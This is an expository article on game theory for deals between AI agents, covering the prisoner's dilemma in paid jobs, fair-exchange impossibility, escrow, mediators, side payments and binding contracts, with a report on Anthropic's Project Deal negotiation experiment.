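# Trusted mediators, escrow and smart contracts for bargaining between AI agents

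## Why a deal between two AI agents needs a third party

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching, writing code, sending messages and, increasingly, spending money. Agents with different owners can bargain with or hire each other. Human strangers have long relied on third parties when they trade, and developers are now building the same arrangements for agents. A mediator proposes terms, or chooses actions for parties that delegate the choice to it. Escrow keeps the money with a third party or a program until a stated condition is met. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules, can hold the money without a company as an intermediary.

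A client agent wants a labelled dataset that is worth 150 to it, and a provider agent can produce the dataset at a cost of 60. They agree on a price of 100. Each then decides whether to keep its side of the deal without knowing what the other will do.

| | Provider delivers | Provider does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays | client 50, provider 40 | client −100, provider 100 |
| Client does not pay | client 150, provider −60 | client 0, provider 0 |

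If the client pays, the provider ends with 40 if it delivers and 100 if it doesn't. If the client doesn't pay, the provider loses 60 if it delivers and nothing if it doesn't. Either way, cheating leaves the provider better off by 60, the cost of the work. Likewise, the client is better off by 100 if it doesn't pay, whatever the provider does. Game theorists call an action a dominant strategy when it is at least as good as any other whatever the other side does, and in this deal cheating is dominant for both. No work and no payment is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither party can gain by changing its own alone. Both end with 0, when an honest exchange would have given the client 50 and the provider 40. This makes the deal a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which dominant strategies lead both players to a result that both like less than another available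 one.

Either agent may cheat even if it trusts the other. For example, a provider that is certain the client will pay still earns more by cheating.

Taking turns does not help either, because the agent that moves second gets what it wants before it has to deliver. This problem affects x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services. The server answers a request with the web's "Payment Required" code, and the agent pays and gets its result. *A402* (2026), a proposal to repair the protocol, points out that payment comes before delivery, so a dishonest or broken provider can keep the money and withhold the result. Providers that run the job before the payment is final risk not being paid.

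The two agents lack commitment, a promise that its maker cannot later take back. The promise also has to be conditional. A client that binds itself to pay 100 whether or not the dataset arrives only makes itself worse off, because the provider still prefers the 100 it gets without delivering to the 40 it gets by delivering. If the client were bound to pay if and only if the dataset arrived, the provider would get 40 by delivering and 0 otherwise, so it would deliver. But the client cannot make that promise binding by its own word. Something outside the client has to stop it from changing its mind, and somebody has to determine whether the dataset arrived.

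### Payment in instalments

An obvious remedy is to split the deal into parts. Suppose the provider delivers the dataset in ten parts, each worth 15 to the client and costing 6 to make, and the client pays 10 after each. Neither side ever has more than a tenth of the deal at risk. The idea dates back to at least 1999, when the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm described eMediator, a commerce server with a planner that divides an exchange between anonymous parties into chunks so that it can go ahead without enforcement.

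The problem starts with the last part. Once the tenth part has arrived, the client has everything it wanted and gains nothing by paying the final 10. A provider that foresees this will not make the tenth part. The client then has no reason to make the ninth payment, because no more work will follow. The same reasoning applies to each earlier part, so the provider never makes even the first. Real traders seldom reason through ten steps like this, and a small enough final part may not be worth stealing, so instalments do reduce the damage. They help least when the parts are not equally valuable. A program that will not run until its last file arrives is worth almost nothing when nine tenths of it has been delivered, so the last part accounts for nearly all of the 150.

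### The impossibility of fair exchange

Computer scientists reached a stronger conclusion by studying whether two parties can swap digital items over a network so that neither can end up with both. *Fair Exchange*, a 2003 survey by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sets three requirements for such a protocol. First, if both parties want the exchange and follow the rules, each gets the other's item. Second, the exchange always ends for a party that follows the rules, either in success or in cancellation. Third, if somebody cheats, no honest party loses anything valuable.

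Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that no protocol between two mutually distrustful parties can do this without a trusted third party. Pagnia and colleagues outline the proof, which works by contradiction:

1. Suppose such a protocol exists. It must finish, so there is some message, the *n*th, after which the client can reconstruct the provider's item and before which it cannot.
2. The provider sends that message. Since it does not trust the client, it will do so only if it already has what it needs to obtain the client's item.
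3. Just before the *n*th message, therefore, the provider can obtain the client's item and the client cannot obtain the provider's. The provider can stop there, and the protocol was not fair after all.

Michael Rabin independently made much the same argument about the exchange of secrets. Torabi Dashti and Mauw observe in a later survey, *Fair Exchange*, that the result holds even on a network that delivers every message within a known time, because the problem comes entirely from the party that withholds the last message.

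Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved a second impossibility result in 1999. They assumed that parties may crash and that the network has no limit on delay, so an agent waiting for a reply cannot tell a slow partner from a crashed one. They showed that any method of fair exchange under these conditions would also solve distributed consensus, the task of getting separate computers to agree on a value, which earlier work had proved impossible in such a network. Torabi Dashti and Mauw stress that neither impossibility result implies the other. The 1999 result applies even when both agents are honest, if one of them hangs halfway through a job.

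The older theorem has a loophole, because its proof relies on a single message that takes a party from having nothing to having everything. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) avoids such a message by having the two signers reveal secrets to each other one bit at a time. A signer who quits late, one bit ahead, leaves the other with about twice as much computing to finish, which is tolerably unfair. However, the scheme assumes that both sides have roughly equal computing power, and it works only for secrets that the receiver can recognise as genuine on arrival, such as a signature or a key. The first condition fails when an agent on a rented server deals with one backed by a data centre, and the second fails for most paid work, which the receiver cannot verify on arrival.

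The theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible behaviour, including spite. Parties that care only about their own gain can sometimes manage without such a guarantee. Torabi Dashti and Mauw give the example of a passenger who tears a 100-euro note in two and hands half to the taxi driver before the ride. The passenger has already given up the money, so they gain nothing by keeping the other half at the end, and the driver has good reason to complete the ride. A malicious driver can still walk off and leave the passenger 100 euros poorer. The trick also depends on a third party, the bank, which will honour the rejoined note but neither half alone.

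The simplest way to make an exchange fair is for both sides to send their items to a trusted intermediary, which forwards them once both have arrived. The third party can also do much less. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* gives a scheme in which a judge acts only when somebody misbehaves, rules by a simple calculation and keeps no records. The scheme stays fair even when the parties have very different computing power. The third party doesn't have to be a person or a firm. *FileBounty* (2020), a system for selling data files, reports that researchers now generally treat smart contracts as trusted third parties. Pagnia and colleagues require that the parties know which rules the third party follows and that it eventually answers. They add that most people leave the inspection of its code to experts, so trusting the third party means trusting the experts.

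### What is different about AI agents

Human merchants face the same payoffs and still trade, partly because they expect to meet again. Suppose that after each job the client and the provider will deal again with probability *p*, and that each refuses all further business with a partner that has cheated it. An honest provider can expect a total of 40/(1 − *p*), while a cheating one gets 100 once, so the provider does at least as well by being honest if *p* is at least 0.6. An honest client can expect 50/(1 − *p*), compared with 150 for cheating, so the client needs *p* to be at least two thirds. The deal can therefore hold without a third party if the chance of another job is greater than two thirds.

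That mechanism is weaker between AI agents. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes how an agent can create an identity by generating a pair of cryptographic keys, without any authority's approval, in markets where millions of agents may appear, deal and vanish within seconds. Threatening not to deal again does not deter a provider that can return a moment later under a new key. Many encounters will also be one-off, which puts *p* near zero.

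The merchant's other option is to go to court. Xu argues that an agent has no legal status, owns nothing that a creditor could seize and cannot be sued. This is overstated for today's agents, since Xu acknowledges that a human still holds the bank account, the legal identity or the keys behind them (Xu is arguing for blockchains on which agents would need no such sponsor). But the accountable party behind an electronic agent may be impossible to trace or may live under another country's law, as Torabi Dashti and Mauw noted long before language models. Even a client that finds the owner is unlikely to go to court over 100.

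Small losses matter when agents trade quickly. Xu imagines agents that perform millions of tasks a day for fractions of a cent each, and no person can check deals at that rate. A provider that cheats by a small amount each time may do so thousands of times before anybody looks.

Pagnia and colleagues point out that if a trusted party can undo one half of an exchange, the side that gives that half can safely go first. A client can safely pay first by credit card, for example, because the card company can reverse the charge. Delivered work can't be undone in this way, because the client can always keep a copy. Many agents, however, pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers tie to the value of a currency, and a completed transfer on a blockchain has no built-in way to be reversed. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) explains that agents use stablecoins because card payments commonly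 take one to three business days to settle, and a fixed fee of 30 cents takes nearly all of a 31-cent payment. This reasoning is sound for a call to a data service but much weaker for a 100-dollar job, where the standard card rate the study cites, 2.9% plus 30 cents, comes to 3.20 dollars.

Even so, agents trade without protection. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), cites more than 3 million dollars in agent-to-agent transactions on one platform, Virtuals, with no escrow and no check on the work. The figure comes from the proposers of a standard for escrowed jobs, and nobody has audited it. It also doesn't show how many of those deals went bad.

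### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives the fullest picture so far of agents bargaining for real people over real goods. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of 100 dollars. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to negotiate. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel, and closed deals without asking their owners. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total.

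Three of the four parallel runs were only for study, and in two of the four, participants were randomly assigned either the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price in the market was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Participants with the weaker agent did not notice the disadvantage, and rated their deals as fair as the others did.

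The agents in Project Deal only had to agree on terms. They never had to make one another perform. The participants brought the snowboards and ping-pong balls to the office and swapped them in person, and Anthropic settled everybody's balance afterwards with gift cards. The traders were colleagues who would see each other the next morning, so *p* was close to one, and their employer kept the accounts. Project Deal shows that agents can bargain competently, but it did not test whether strangers' agents would keep their bargains. Anthropic notes that the legal and policy frameworks for such trade do not exist yet.

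### Four jobs for a third party

First, a third party can set the terms. The client and the provider would both gain from any price between 60 and 150, but the client wants a lower price and the provider a higher one. Each also has a reason to hide its limit, which is the most the client would pay or the least the provider would accept. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a buyer's agent must know the most its owner would pay, but a seller's agent that learns this number knows how far it can push. A mediator that hears both limits in confidence can propose a price without passing either on.

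Agreeing on a price doesn't prevent cheating, so a third party may also hold the two sides to the deal. If it can fine the provider more than 60 for failing to deliver and the client more than 100 for failing to pay, keeping the deal becomes the dominant strategy for both, and they no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. But an agent with an empty wallet and a newly created key can ignore the fines, because there is nothing to take from it.

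A third party solves this problem by holding the money. The client hands over the 100 before work begins, so it cannot keep the money once the dataset arrives. The provider then has to trust only whoever holds the deposit, not the client.

Someone must still judge whether the provider performed, but it need not be the party holding the money. Pagnia and colleagues note that one trusted party can carry out the exchange while another checks the goods. Checking is easy for a digital coin or a signature but hard for most of what clients want to buy. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a client that wants a text on some subject and tests for it by scanning for a list of keywords. A provider that has seen the test can put the keywords into any text, pass, and collect the payment of 100.

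## Mediators that act for the agents who delegate to them

A third party can hold two agents to a deal without fining either, if both let it act for them. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz set out the standard model of such a mediator in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009). Before anyone moves, the mediator publishes a plan listing the actions it will take for each group of agents that might delegate to it. Each agent then delegates or plays for itself, and the mediator carries out the plan for the group that delegated. It has no power over the other agents.

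*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) restates the model formally. A mediator consists of a set of messages that each agent may send it and a rule for every non-empty group of agents. The rule takes the group's messages and returns a joint action for its members, which may be random. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a mediator that accepts only one message, "act for me", can sustain in equilibrium anything it could sustain with a richer language. If everybody delegates and no agent would gain by withdrawing alone, the result is a mediated equilibrium.

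### Recommending and acting

An older and weaker kind of mediator only gives advice. In the correlated equilibrium that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a neutral mediator draws a combination of actions at random, from a distribution that all the players know, and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring the advice while the others follow it.

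Advice is enough when the players mainly need to coordinate. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two parties who both want one indivisible item. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, they get nothing. A mediator can toss a coin to decide which party to tell to insist and which to tell to yield. The party told to yield would get nothing by insisting, so it obeys, and each party's expected payoff is 2.5.

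In a prisoner's dilemma, a mediator that only gives advice cannot get agents to cooperate. An agent advised to cooperate still earns more by defecting, whatever the other agent was told, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. Kalai and colleagues trace the difference between mediators that advise and mediators that act to what happens after an agent deviates. Once an agent has received advice, it cannot change the other side's action. But if it withdraws from a mediator that acts, the mediator changes what it plays for those who remain, which gives the agent a reason to stay.

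Advisers can still help when a game has many players with private information. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) describes how to add an adviser to such a game so that the players reach an equilibrium they could have reached with full information about each other. But that is an equilibrium of the original game, so a prisoner's dilemma would still end in defection.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a mediator

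Suppose two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A mediator announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and defect for the delegating agent if only one does. Each agent can now cooperate, defect or delegate. In each cell of the table, the row agent's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
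|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Delegate | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The mediator defects for a lone delegator, so delegating earns the same as defecting against a cooperator (3) or a defector (1). Against another delegator, delegating earns 2, defecting 1 and cooperating 0. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, since it never earns less than another action and sometimes earns more. Mutual delegation is an equilibrium because an agent that withdraws earns 1 or 0 instead of 2.

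Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. An agent that is certain the other will defect gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so it has no reason to change. But this equilibrium is fragile, because any chance that the other agent will delegate makes delegating the better choice. If the other agent delegates with probability *q* and otherwise defects, delegating earns 1 + *q* on average and defecting earns 1.

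The same plan works for the dataset. If both agents delegate, the mediator pays the 100 and delivers the data, and the client ends with 50 and the provider with 40. If only one delegates, the mediator cheats on its behalf. A client that withdraws alone gets 0 if it doesn't pay and loses 100 if it does. A provider that withdraws alone gets 0 if it doesn't deliver and loses 60 if it does. No fines are needed, and an agent with no money faces the same incentives as a rich one.

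### Groups that deviate together

Even in a Nash equilibrium, two or more agents might gain by changing their actions together, for example if several providers agreed to withdraw from a mediator. In a strong equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1959, no group can change its members' actions so that every member is better off. A strong mediated equilibrium is a strong equilibrium of the game that includes the mediator.

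In the table above, mutual defection fails this test because both agents could switch to delegating and raise their payoffs from 1 to 2 each. Mutual delegation passes because no cell gives both agents more than 2. So an analyst who expects the agents to be able to talk has a reason to predict mutual delegation.

Strong equilibria seldom exist without a mediator. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* summarises when a mediator can create one in symmetric games, where the agents are interchangeable. A symmetric game is balanced if the largest possible total payoff can be divided so that no group could do better for its members by acting alone. Every balanced symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium that achieves this total.

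Another result does not require balance, but it covers only groups of up to *k* agents. In a symmetric game with *n* agents, the mediator can always produce an equilibrium that protects against such groups if *k*! (that is, 1 × 2 × … × *k*) divides *n*. The guarantee therefore requires an even number of agents for pairs, a multiple of 6 for groups of up to three, and a multiple of 120 for groups of up to five. When *k*! does not divide *n*, such an equilibrium may or may not exist, so going from 120 agents to 121 removes the guarantee even against pairs.

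These conditions fit a market of agents badly. Agents come and go, and one owner may run many accounts (Sybil identities), so *n* and the size of the group that might desert the mediator are unknown. Clients and providers are also not interchangeable. This does no harm in a single job, because no outcome gives both parties more than the 50 and 40 they get from an honest exchange.

### The commitment folk theorem

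Kalai and colleagues asked how much two players can achieve if each can make its action depend on the other's commitment. Each player chooses a commitment device, which is a rule that sets its owner's action in response to the other player's device. For example, a divorcing couple might each hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everybody else, while a tough lawyer always fights. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, and the lawyers cooperate when both spouses do so. The mediator's plan in the table above follows the same logic.

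A device has to respond to the other device rather than to the action it produces, because otherwise the rules can contradict each other. If two shops both advertise "we will undercut any competitor by $50", no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Using a device is voluntary. A player may still choose its action without one, and the opponent's device then has no information about which action it chose.

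The theorem shows that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a single set of voluntary devices whose equilibria include every pair of average payoffs the players could reach by coordinating, as long as each player gets at least its security level. A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself against an opponent whose only aim is to hurt it. Repeated play can support the same range of outcomes, but here the players meet only once.

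The proof builds the devices explicitly. Each player submits a proposed lottery over joint outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action.

1. If the two proposals match, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole part of the sum and use the remainder to draw an outcome from the lottery. When one player picks its number at random, the remainder is random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw.
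2. If the proposals differ, both players' fallback actions take effect. In equilibrium each fallback is the action that holds the opponent to its security level, so a player can't gain by proposing something else.

In the dataset job, each side can secure 0 by refusing to pay or to deliver. The honest exchange, worth 50 to the client and 40 to the provider, is therefore an equilibrium of the game with commitment devices. The devices can also support lopsided deals as equilibria, including two lotteries. In one, the provider always delivers and the client pays only 60% of the time, which gives the client 90 and the provider 0. In the other, the client always pays and the provider delivers two times in three, which gives the client 0 and the provider 60.

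Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the parties still have to settle on one of these many equilibria. They think ordinary conversation will usually be enough, just as a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office manage to sign the same contract. This is plausible when the parties agree about what is fair, but less plausible when each prefers a different contract.

Later work extended the theorem to players with private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) characterises the outcomes they can reach if they commit after learning that information. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, commitment devices can also disclose the information conditionally, and under certain assumptions the players reach efficient outcomes without a third party.

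### Punishing and Pareto mediators

In the prisoner's dilemma, carrying out the mediator's threat doesn't hurt a lone delegator, who would have wanted to defect anyway. In most games, carrying it out does hurt the agents who delegate. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis et al., 2021) gives the example of a platform for restaurant reservations. To deter diners from choosing their own restaurant, the platform threatens to send everyone else to the same one. If it carries out the threat, most of the diners it sends there go hungry.

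A punishing mediator plays the joint action with the largest total payoff if every agent has delegated to it. If any agent has not, it chooses the delegators' actions to make the outsiders' total payoff as low as possible, however much the delegators lose.

Their alternative, the Pareto mediator, never uses delegators as a weapon. Each agent submits an action and states whether it delegates. If at least two do, the mediator proceeds as follows:

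1. It works out what every agent would get if all of them played the actions they submitted.
2. It holds the actions of the outsiders fixed and considers every combination of actions for the delegators.
3. It discards any combination that would leave a delegator with less than in step 1.
4. From the rest, it plays the combination with the largest total payoff for the delegators.

If both agents in the prisoner's dilemma submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator replaces the outcome that gives them 1 each with one that gives them 2 each. The submitted action serves as a bargaining position, and a generous one can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the provider submits "deliver" and the client "do not pay", and both delegate. The client would get 150, more than in any other outcome, so the mediator has to leave the actions unchanged and the provider loses 60. If the provider submits "do not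 deliver" instead, it ends up with 40.

McAleer and colleagues proved two results for two-player games. First, delegating an action to the Pareto mediator is never worse for a player than playing it directly. Second, any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which neither player randomises) where both players delegate has a total payoff at least as high as that of any pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game. Neither proof covers games with three or more players, where not delegating can be the better choice.

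The punishing mediator works well in theory because in equilibrium every agent delegates and it never has to punish, but agents that are still learning are not in equilibrium. Suppose ten agents each delegate nine times out of ten, independently. All ten delegate in only about 35% of rounds, and in the other 65% the mediator has the delegators punish the agents that did not delegate. The punishment also hurts the delegators, who learn that delegating gives low payoffs and do it less often, which makes the next punishment more likely.

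The simulations used games with random payoffs, played by simple learners that mostly repeated whichever choice had given them the highest payoff. The punishing mediator did as well as the Pareto mediator when there were two players with two actions each. It fell further behind as the researchers added players or actions, and few agents delegated to it in games with many actions. The researchers tested only small games, because their mediator searched through every outcome.

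The restaurant game used Yelp reviews from Massachusetts, with 300 restaurants that each had a capacity of one to ten. When the platform's predicted ratings matched the diners' real tastes, the Pareto mediator achieved nearly the same total as a central planner that assigned everyone a table. When private tastes outweighed the ratings, the mediator did much better, because the planner kept sending people to places they disliked, while diners in the mediated game could stop delegating. The second result may be more useful for agents that work for people, since no mediator will know exactly what each owner wants.

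In a final experiment, two agents shared a small world where apples grew only if somebody cleaned the river. At the start of each episode, each agent could hand all its later moves to a mediator. If both agents delegated, the Pareto mediator and the punishing mediator both played a cooperative policy trained beforehand. If only one delegated, the Pareto mediator did not intervene, while the punishing mediator attacked the agent that had not delegated. The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time but never learned to delegate to the punishing one. Because there were only two agents, the experiment could not show whether an agent would free-ride on a deal between others.

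### Mediators that learn their plan

Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator at the same time as the agents, using reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward. Their main problem was free-riding. Their naive mediator maximised the total payoff of the agents that delegated to it. This worked in a prisoner's dilemma, where both agents learned to delegate about 96% of the time. The mediator learned on its own to cooperate when both agents delegated and to defect when only one did. Without a mediator, the agents almost always defected.

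The naive mediator failed when a third agent was added. In the public goods game, each of three agents has one unit, which it may contribute or keep. The game doubles all contributions and divides the result equally among the three, whether or not they contributed. The naive mediator contributes for any two agents that delegate. Those two then gain a third of a unit each, while the outsider gains four thirds. The outsider would gain only one unit by joining, so one agent stays out.

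To fix this, a second mediator was trained under two constraints. An agent that delegates must do at least as well as it would outside, and an agent outside must do no better than it would by delegating. When two agents delegate, the best plan that satisfies both constraints is to contribute for them only 75% of the time. The outsider's expected gain then drops to 1, which is what it would get by joining. This still punishes the outsider, but mildly, and it lowers the expected gain of each agent in the pair by only a twelfth of a unit. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time.

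The difference was larger with ten or 25 agents than with three. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward with three agents was 0.65 under the naive mediator and 0.89 under the constrained one. With ten agents the rewards were 0.005 and 0.83, and with 25 they were 0.01 and 0.82.

A mediator can also drive agents away if it raises the total payoff at one agent's expense. Ivanov and colleagues gave one player in a prisoner's dilemma an extra action that left it with 0 and the other player with 5. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2, a lower total, so the naive mediator chose the extra action, and the player left with 0 learned not to delegate. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the extra action about 40%, and both agents delegated at least 98% of the time. A marketplace that maximises total trade could lose its providers in the same way as the naive mediator.

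The length of the commitment also mattered. In one two-stage game, the first agent lost 1 from cooperation at the first stage and gained 2 from it at the second. The first agent delegated at the first stage about 1% of the time when the agents could decide separately at each stage, and 99% of the time when one decision covered both. A provider that bears its costs early and is paid late is in a similar position, and would do better to delegate the whole job than to decide at each step.

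In both sets of experiments, agents learned from scratch over many rounds of small games with known payoffs. Researchers have since given similar choices to language models, which already have tendencies from training and may encounter a mediator only once.

### What the mediator has to see and control

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator that knows only who has delegated can make delegation the best choice for every group of agents, whatever everyone else does. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz found in *Group Dominant Strategies* that this is essentially the only game where so little information is enough. In other games, the mediator must also see what the agents who haven't delegated do before it acts for those who have. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz picture it on a router that carries every agent's messages. A payment platform comes close to this for deals made on the platform, but it can't see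 what agents do elsewhere. In many games, including zero-sum ones, where one side's gain is the other's loss, even a fully informed mediator can't make delegation the best choice for every group regardless of what others do.

A plan can influence an agent only if that agent knows about it and believes that the other side's delegation is real. Kalai and colleagues report that economists disagree about the effect of delegation that the other side can't observe. According to a 1985 argument, it could not really change the equilibrium, but according to one from 1993, it could change payoffs drastically under a stricter notion of equilibrium.

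A mediator can easily act for an agent when the action is a payment, because the agent can give it control of a wallet. The model assumes that no agent can pretend to delegate and then deviate, so the agent must also give up its own access. An agent that keeps a copy of the key can empty the wallet before the mediator pays.

Delivering a dataset is harder, because the provider first has to spend 60 making it. If the provider makes it and hands it over, and the client turns out not to have delegated, the mediator withholds the dataset, but the provider still loses 60 instead of getting the 0 shown in the table. Delegating is therefore no longer weakly dominant. The mediator could collect both delegations before the work starts, but it would then need a way to make the provider do the work, for instance by running the provider's software itself. If it can't, it controls only the client's half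 of the deal and the arrangement is a form of escrow.

The mediator must also follow its plan. Ivanov and colleagues rely on a central program to do this and repeat Monderer and Tennenholtz's question of whether cryptography could replace it. A smart contract can replace it for actions that consist of moving assets on the contract's blockchain, since anyone can read its rules in advance. An agent that uses a private mediator has little evidence of whether the mediator followed its plan. A client that delegates and gets nothing cannot tell whether the provider did not delegate or somebody bribed the mediator.

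## Binding contracts, side payments and the misuse of commitment

Unlike a mediator that acts for the agents, a binding contract leaves them to choose their own actions. It changes the payoff of each action through side payments, which are transfers between the parties that depend on what each of them does. The simplest is a breach penalty, a sum that a party owes the other for failing to perform.

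Suppose the client and the provider have signed a contract with a breach penalty of *F*. Since cheating saves the provider 60 and the client 100, the provider delivers if *F* is at least 60 and the client pays if *F* is at least 100. The smallest single penalty that makes performance an equilibrium is therefore 100, and any larger one makes performance strictly better for both sides. With a penalty of 110, the payoffs are:

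| | Provider delivers | Provider does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays | client 50, provider 40 | client 10, provider −10 |
| Client does not pay | client 40, provider 50 | client 0, provider 0 |

A breach penalty compensates the victim, unlike a fine paid to a third party. A client that pays and receives nothing ends up with 10 instead of −100.

Parties that perform never pay the penalty, so they can set it well above the minimum. They may have to, because if the provider can prove non-payment only half the time, the penalty must be 200 to have the same effect. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) sets the penalty at 6, twice the value of one traded unit, in a simulated market of language-model agents. The victim must also be able to collect the money, so many designs require a deposit in advance.

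### Promises made by one side alone

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain freely and at no cost will reach the arrangement with the largest total value, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. Those who gain from a change can pay those who lose from it. This suggests that two players in a prisoner's dilemma could pay each other to cooperate.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) works through such a case. Its game has the same incentives as the earlier one in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and a lone defector gets 3. Before acting, each player makes a binding promise to pay the other 1 if the other cooperates. A lone defector now ends up with 2, the same as it would get by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

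But the players also choose which promises to make. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that if all players make binding promises at the same time, with no limit on their size, some games that had an efficient equilibrium lose it. A prisoner's dilemma with a stronger temptation to defect illustrates the problem. Mutual cooperation gives 3 each, mutual defection gives 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Suppose each player has promised the other 2 for cooperating, which is enough to support cooperation. Player A can do better by replacing its promise with two others:

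1. A will pay B 10 if A itself cooperates.
2. A will pay B 1.5 if A defects and B cooperates.

The first promise makes defection A's dominant strategy. Knowing that A will defect, B cooperates, because it gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A ends up with 3.5 instead of 3, but the total falls from 6 to 5. By adjusting the two promises, A can secure almost 4 against any promise B makes, and B can do the same against A. The game never yields more than 6 in total, so no fixed pair of promises is stable.

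In the dataset job, the client could promise 61 for delivery and then not pay the agreed 100. The provider earns a profit of 1 by delivering and 0 otherwise, so it delivers, and the client keeps 89. The work still gets done, because the price only moves money between the two, but the provider loses nearly all of its profit.

A promise to pay can work as a threat. Geffner and colleagues describe two drivers heading towards each other. Their combined payoff is highest when the first swerves and gets 1 while the second goes straight and gets 2. The first driver promises to pay the second 20 if this outcome occurs. This makes swerving so expensive for the first driver that it will certainly go straight, so the second has to swerve. The first driver then gets 2 without paying anything, and the second gets 0.

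### Contracts that both sides accept

These manoeuvres work because the other side has no say in the promise. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts that any party can refuse. One agent proposes a rule that transfers reward between the agents depending on the situation and everyone's actions. The rule may include a payment for signing. If all the others accept, the contract binds everyone, and if any refuses, they play the original game.

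In their prisoner's dilemma, the contract requires a defector to pay the other player 1.5, which makes cooperation the dominant strategy. Both players sign because without the contract they would both defect and be worse off.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can see the whole state of the game and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the largest possible total payoff. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the agents' strategies remain best responses at every point in the game, which rules out empty threats. The result holds because no agent will sign for less than it would get by refusing, so the proposer can get at most the largest possible total minus what the others would get without a contract. Some contract gives the proposer exactly that amount, but the proposer can get it only by maximising the total.

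The proof also shows that the proposer keeps the entire gain. In the dataset job, refusing is worth 0 to both the client and the provider, so whichever makes the only offer gets all 90. The right to refuse protects an agent from loss but doesn't give it a share of the gain. Letting agents take turns to propose does not reliably help, because the theorem can fail with two or more proposers. An agent may use one contract to improve what it would get by refusing the next, which reduces the total. Designers can cap the transfers to make results fairer, but this may also reduce the total.

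The researchers tested contracts with two, four and eight agents that learned by reinforcement. They compared contracts with gifts, which were rewards that agents could choose to give each other after acting. Gifts cannot change a game's equilibria, because an agent that has already received what it wanted has no reason to give. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total reward at all three group sizes, while agents with only gifts, or with neither, ended up at the poor equilibrium.

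Payments can win agreement from agents that would otherwise gain nothing from a contract. In one of the harder games, an ambulance loses 100 for every step it is delayed behind cars that lose only 1 per step. The cars gain nothing from letting it pass, but the ambulance can pay them to do so. In a version of the game with apples and a river, agents paid each other to clean the river. Ordinary learning often failed there with more agents, because a proposer cannot judge a contract until the others have learned how to respond to it. The researchers therefore trained the agents under random contracts first, and only then let them learn which contracts to propose and accept. In the complex games, this method almost always matched or beat a central program that controlled all the agents.

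The researchers wrote the form of each contract by hand, so the agents chose little more than the size of the payment, which the software always applied. Agents built on language models could write their own terms, although *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that such agents do poorly in asymmetric settings.

### Promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues asked whether players could reach an efficient deal without giving one player the sole right to propose. They first considered holding a vote once players have made all their promises, in which any player can cancel all of them. This works in theory, but it lets players undo promises that were supposed to be binding.

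Their alternative is to build up the promises in rounds. In each round, every player may make a binding promise to give up an amount under a small cap, which is either paid to another player or destroyed. Everyone sees the new promises, and another round follows only if all players agree. Otherwise, they play the game with the promises made so far.

Applied to the dataset job with a cap of 10, the procedure could run as follows:

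1. In each round, the client promises to destroy another 10 of its own money if the provider delivers and it doesn't pay.
2. The provider promises to destroy another 10 of its own if the client pays and it doesn't deliver.
3. If either departs from this pattern, the other ends the process, and they do not trade.
4. After 11 rounds, each would lose 110 by cheating a partner that performs. They stop there and carry out the deal.

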